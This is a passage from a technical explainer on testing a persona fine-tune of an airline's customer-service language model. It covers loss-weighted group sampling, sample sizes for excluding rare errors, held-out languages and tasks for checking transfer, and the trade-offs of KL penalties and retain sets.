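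The developer can also choose a weighting between equal and worst-group. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) gives more weight to groups with high losses but penalizes the weights' KL divergence from equal weights. With penalty strength $\gamma$, the best weight for group $i$ is proportional to $e^{L_i/\gamma}$, where $L_i$ is the group's loss. Suppose one of eight settings has a loss of 0.30 and the others 0.02. That setting then gets 16% of the weight with $\gamma = 1$ and 70% with $\gamma = 0.1$, compared with 12.5% under equal weights.

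*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the worst-group idea to language models, grouping prompts by difficulty. No published study seems to have compared these weightings for a persona edit. Equal weights seem like a sensible start for the airline, with more weight added to any setting where errors stay common. The developer can still choose examples within each setting by loss gap.

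### How many conversations to test

Some errors should almost never happen, such as cancelling a booking without asking. If the true error rate in a setting is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test has not excluded with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996.

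| Error rate to exclude | Conversations per setting | Eight settings | All 64 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2,400 | 19,200 |
| 0.4% | 750 | 6,000 | 48,000 |

The numbers apply to each setting separately. If the developer drew 2,400 test conversations in proportion to expected use, setting 8 would supply 48 of them, and finding no errors in those 48 would rule out only error rates above about 6%.

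The conversations also have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts don't count as 300 independent samples, and neither do 300 versions of one template. If the test finds one error, ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 470 conversations instead of 300. The developer should fix the sample size in advance rather than extend the test until it passes. If the judge catches only 80% of errors, the required sample rises from 300 to 375. These sample sizes give 95% confidence for each setting separately, and 95% confidence in all eight at once would take about 500 conversations per setting.

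The rule does not help with errors that the reference model already makes. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% with reasonable reliability, the developer would need about 2,200 conversations from each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same prompts.

Frequent failures take far fewer conversations to find. If a model fails in 30% of conversations in a setting, a sample of ten will include at least one failure 97% of the time. Testing all 64 combinations this way takes only 640 conversations. The developer should therefore start with ten conversations in every combination, then use the larger samples in settings where even a rare error would do serious harm.

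### Leaving Polish out

In a trial run, the developer leaves Polish out of both the persona examples and the retain set to test whether the protection reaches settings outside the retain set. The array makes this easy because the six remaining rows still contain every pair of the remaining levels.

The developer trains three versions of the model on the same persona examples: one without retain data, one with the six settings and one with all eight. The last two use the same total number of retained prompts. Suppose the share of Polish replies with a wrong refund rule is as follows.

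| Model | Wrong refund rule in Polish |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% |
| Edited, no retain data | 12% |
| Edited, retain data without Polish | 5% |
| Edited, retain data with Polish | 3% |

The edit caused a rise of 10 points, and retain data in the other three languages prevented 7 of those points. This would be encouraging for an airline that plans to add Portuguese next year, because its existing retain data might partly protect the new language too. If the third figure had been 11% instead of 5%, each new language would need its own retain data. With 300 conversations per model, the developer could tell 5% from 12% but not reliably from 3%, so the benefit of adding Polish retain data would remain uncertain.

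The airline serves Polish customers, so the developer should include the Polish data when training the final model. Polish then no longer tests transfer, and the developer needs another held-out setting. Baggage claims could serve if the developer keeps them out of both the persona examples and the retain set in every language. They would test transfer to a new task rather than a new language. If the final model still handles them as the reference model does, this is evidence that protection extends to tasks nobody sampled.

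### The costs of preserving too much

Adding settings and raising $\lambda$ can improve the results of every preservation test while the model hardly becomes warmer. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, small models trained on mathematics or coding also changed on measures of safety, truthfulness and other traits. As the KL coefficient rose from 0 to 0.5, the average change fell from 4.7 to 2.3 points, and the number of clearly shifted results fell from 32 to 13 out of 112. But the penalty reduced improvements as well as damage. Like the penalty that blocked Kaczér and colleagues' arithmetic task, it applied to the fine-tuning inputs. Separate retain prompts should interfere less, but may still interfere where they resemble the conversations that should change.

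The developer should therefore measure warmth at several values of $\lambda$ and choose the smallest that keeps errors within the limits set in advance. Warmth has to be measured separately in each setting, because a model could become warmer in English while its Spanish replies stay as curt as before. A test that measured only unwanted changes would give those Spanish replies a perfect score.

A retain set also preserves the reference model's mistakes, such as a wrong refund deadline in Hindi, so staff need to check the model's replies before using them and correct any that are wrong. If 300 randomly chosen replies in a setting contain no mistakes, the error rate there is probably below 1%. The airline's rules will also change, and stored replies about last year's baggage allowance would train the next version of the model to give outdated answers.

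Training with a reward doesn't necessarily remove such mistakes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that when reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty, the trained model's preference between two replies differs from the reward model's unless the reference model assigns both the same probability. Suppose the reward model prefers the correct deadline with 80% probability (odds of 4 to 1), but the reference model gives it a probability of only 10% (odds of 1 to 9). With a KL coefficient of 1, the trained model's odds are the product of the two, 4 to 9, so it gives the correct deadline only 31% of the time. Halving the coefficient raises this to 64%. According to the paper, replacing KL with another divergence does not remove the bias.

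A less technical problem is that once the airline has published its list of eight settings, later teams will probably collect data and run tests for only those eight, then report that the model passed. That model could still fail in other settings. Wan and Wang found that of the questions two Qwen models answered correctly under all 25 of the strongest combined changes, the models got 11% to 14% wrong under some other combination, often a milder one.

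The array can partly fix this. Swapping "neutral" and "distressed" in every row gives eight different settings that still contain every pair of levels. They include the sad English speaker with a plain question and a distressed Hindi speaker with tools, both missing from the first table. Swapping the levels of other columns gives more tables, and eight of them together contain each of the 64 combinations exactly once. The airline could test each release with a different table. It would also need some settings from outside the 64, drawn from recent customer conversations by people who don't work on the training data, because passengers will keep using the model in ways the tables don't cover.
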